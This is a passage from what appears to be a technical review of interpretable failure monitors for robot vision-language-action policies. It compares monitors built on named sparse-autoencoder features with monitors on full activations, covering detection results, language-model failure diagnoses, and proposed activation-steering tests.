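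The predictor used SAE features from layer 0, averaged over the image tokens and the last 40 steps. With a low threshold, it flagged 88% of failures before the point of no return but gave false alarms in 64% of successful rollouts. With a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%. Before the point of no return, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

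Recognising the task could explain much of this. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, and ranking all 500 rollouts only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. Individual features have the same problem. For three of the features most closely linked to failure, the 30 rollouts with the strongest activity all came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which failed 88% of the time overall. Feature 480 is better evidence, since 29 of its top 30 rollouts failed and they came from four tasks. It was often active while the hand stayed almost still beside an object. Rogers and colleagues regard such features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes.

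### Splitting the score by concept

The monitor in MIND, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, also produces a score, but each of its inputs belongs to a feature with a name. At every step it stores five numbers per feature:

- whether the feature is on at any token (1 or 0)
- the share of the last 4 steps in which it was on
- the share of the last 16 steps
- the share of the last 64 steps
- how often it switched on or off during the last 16 steps.

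A feature that turned on eight steps ago after a long time off, and has stayed on since, has the values 1, 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The history helps distinguish a hand that is moving down from one that has been hovering for some time. Without the running averages and the switching rate, the monitor's AUROC for OpenVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal.

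These numbers form a vector $z_t$, and a logistic model computes the score $s_t=w^\top z_t+w_0$. To train the model, Ahmed and colleagues label the steps after a rollout goes wrong as failures. They date this point to the last time the robot dropped the object or the time by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever is earlier. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three steps. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training rollouts would trigger a false alarm.

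Because the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average score $\bar s$ on successful steps splits exactly into one term per input:

$$s_t-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar z_j)$$

Here $\bar z_j$ is the average of input $j$ on successful steps. Adding the terms of all features named for a concept gives that concept's contribution.

Suppose a monitor has one feature for "gripper closing next" and one for "gripper near the bowl", and uses only their averages over 16 steps. On successful steps these are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 4 and −5, and the average score is −3. During a failing attempt, the policy keeps preparing to close (0.6) but never represents the hand as near the bowl (0). The contributions are

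$$4\times(0.6-0.1)=2.0, \qquad -5\times(0-0.3)=1.5$$

The score is $-3+2.0+1.5=0.5$, which corresponds to a failure probability of 62%. With a threshold of zero, the monitor would raise an alarm and attribute it mainly to the early decision to close.

If the policy wrongly represents the hand as near the bowl, the second average might be 0.6 instead. Its contribution becomes −1.5, the score falls to −2.5 and the failure probability to 8%. The gripper still closes on air, but the features look like those of an ordinary grasp. The monitor would raise an alarm only later, when features such as "bowl grasped" failed to activate, which would also happen if the bowl had slipped. The monitor can't detect a misjudgement directly because it never compares its features with the true position of the bowl.

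### Detection in simulation and on a robot

Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one that uses the full activation. On π0.5 in LIBERO, with 77 failed and 88 successful test rollouts, the results were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Failures caught | False alarms | Median delay after failure began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | 0.991 | 99% | 3% | 10 steps |
| Full activation | 0.988 | 95% | 6% | 25 steps |

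The AUROCs are effectively equal, and the false alarms amount to about three rollouts versus five. The shorter delay is the clearest advantage, but the result for named features comes from a tree-based model. Its score doesn't split exactly by concept as the linear model's does, so the most accurate detector doesn't provide the exact explanation.

The near-perfect AUROC may also be partly due to the length of failed rollouts. Ahmed and colleagues controlled for length only on LingBot-VLA, by scoring just the first few frames of each attempt. There, the feature-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.72 for pressing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 for a monitor using the full activation. Most of the pot failures happened after the scored frames, so neither monitor could have detected them. However, the alarms on π0.5 reflected more than elapsed time, since a rule that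 raised an alarm when a rollout had lasted unusually long did so 158 steps after the failure began.

For OpenVLA, the two monitors again had similar AUROCs. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, 29% to 38% of the full-activation monitor's alarms came before the labelled start of the failure. For a variant with named features, the share was 7% to 21% across the three suites. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that the named features respond to the failure itself. Some of the earlier alarms could still have been useful warnings, and the restored-state test of Rogers and colleagues would help check whether they were.

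The physical robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 for the stove task (95% interval 0.44 to 0.95) and 0.60 for the cups (0.33 to 0.86). Using the full activation gave AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.61. All four 95% intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from random guessing.

The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in failing attempts showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. This shortage of failure frames affects both training and testing. The robot took 20 steps a second, so if the monitor stored every step, its longest average covered 3.2 seconds and always included frames from before the failure.

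A shortage of attempts is a less likely explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues reduced the OpenVLA training data to match the robot's numbers of failures and successes, the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. But simulated rollouts are also more uniform in other ways. Truncating the failed OpenVLA rollouts two seconds after the failure began would test the effect of early stopping directly.

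Some variants did better on the robot. The best variant for the stove had an AUROC of 0.84. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the set of variants before fitting any of them, but picking the best one afterwards probably exaggerates its performance.

### A correct record and a wrong diagnosis

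To explain an alarm, Ahmed and colleagues give a language model the times at which each named concept was on, what a successful rollout would normally show by then, and the concepts that contributed most. The model writes a short note and assigns the failure to a category. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of its answers about the grasp, hold, placement and motion matched this record. Its category was right for only 15 of 48 failures:

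| Suite | Failures | Language model correct | Fixed rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The fixed rule assigned categories from the same record without using a language model, so poor writing or reasoning by the model can't be the main problem. On the physical stove task, the hand hid the lid in three of the 11 failures, so the true category was known for only eight. Of those eight, the language model got three right and the rule got four.

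An accurate summary of the record can still be wrong about the failure because the record is incomplete or misleading. The record covers only concepts on the list, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the list lacked the task phases needed to distinguish some types of failure. Feature names can also stop fitting when a rollout goes wrong. This happened on the stove task with the features for holding the lid. A note based on those features would describe a failure to place the lid, when the robot never picked it up.

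Another weakness is that the contributions depend on which inputs the logistic model happens to use. If "bowl grasped" and "bowl lifted" always came on together, weights of −4 and 0 would give the same scores as −2 and −2 but a different explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on resampled data, the leading concept usually stayed among the top three, so the fitting procedure is fairly stable. But a concept can predict failure reliably without causing it. In six of Lei and colleagues' 15 tasks, for example, success rose most when they steered activations towards the state that predicted failure.

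Timing further weakens the causal interpretation. The monitor learns from steps after a failure has begun, when the scene already differs from a successful attempt. In one OpenVLA rollout with a black bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, and 30% came from the decision to close the gripper. These signals may reflect the policy's response to a missed grasp rather than the reason for the miss.

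Even a correct category would not explain why the grasp failed. The simulator can show that the robot never grasped the bowl, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. The score of 15 out of 48 therefore measures how well the notes identify what happened, and no experiment has tested how well they identify the error inside the policy.

### Testing a diagnosis by intervention

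Researchers can run such an experiment in a simulator by returning to a moment shortly before the failed grasp and changing one thing. If they think the policy decided to close the gripper too early, they could suppress the features for "gripper closing next" until the hand reaches the bowl, then let the policy continue. The robot should now grasp the bowl if the diagnosis is right. If the policy instead misjudged the position, waiting should usually leave the hand open in the wrong place.

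To test whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position, researchers could shift its representation of the bowl to the true location without changing the closing features. If the misjudged position caused the failure, the hand should then travel the remaining distance before closing. This test requires a direction that reliably controls where the hand reaches, which is harder to find than one that predicts the bowl's position.

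Each edit needs a comparison with unedited continuations from the same state and with equally large edits to unrelated features, because some failed rollouts recover by chance. Rogers and colleagues used four continuations per state, which is too few because if one of four succeeds, the true success rate could be from about 5% to 70%. Overriding the gripper's command to hold it open would be another useful check. If that rescues the grasp and suppressing the features doesn't, the gripper's timing was wrong but the named features did not control it.

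OpenVLA is the easier policy to start with, because clamping its movement features usually moved the arm in the direction each feature was labeled with. In π0.5, clamping features that predicted a movement pushed the arm the opposite way, so suppressing "gripper closing next" might make the gripper close sooner. Researchers would have to measure the effect of the edit on successful rollouts before using it to diagnose a failed one.
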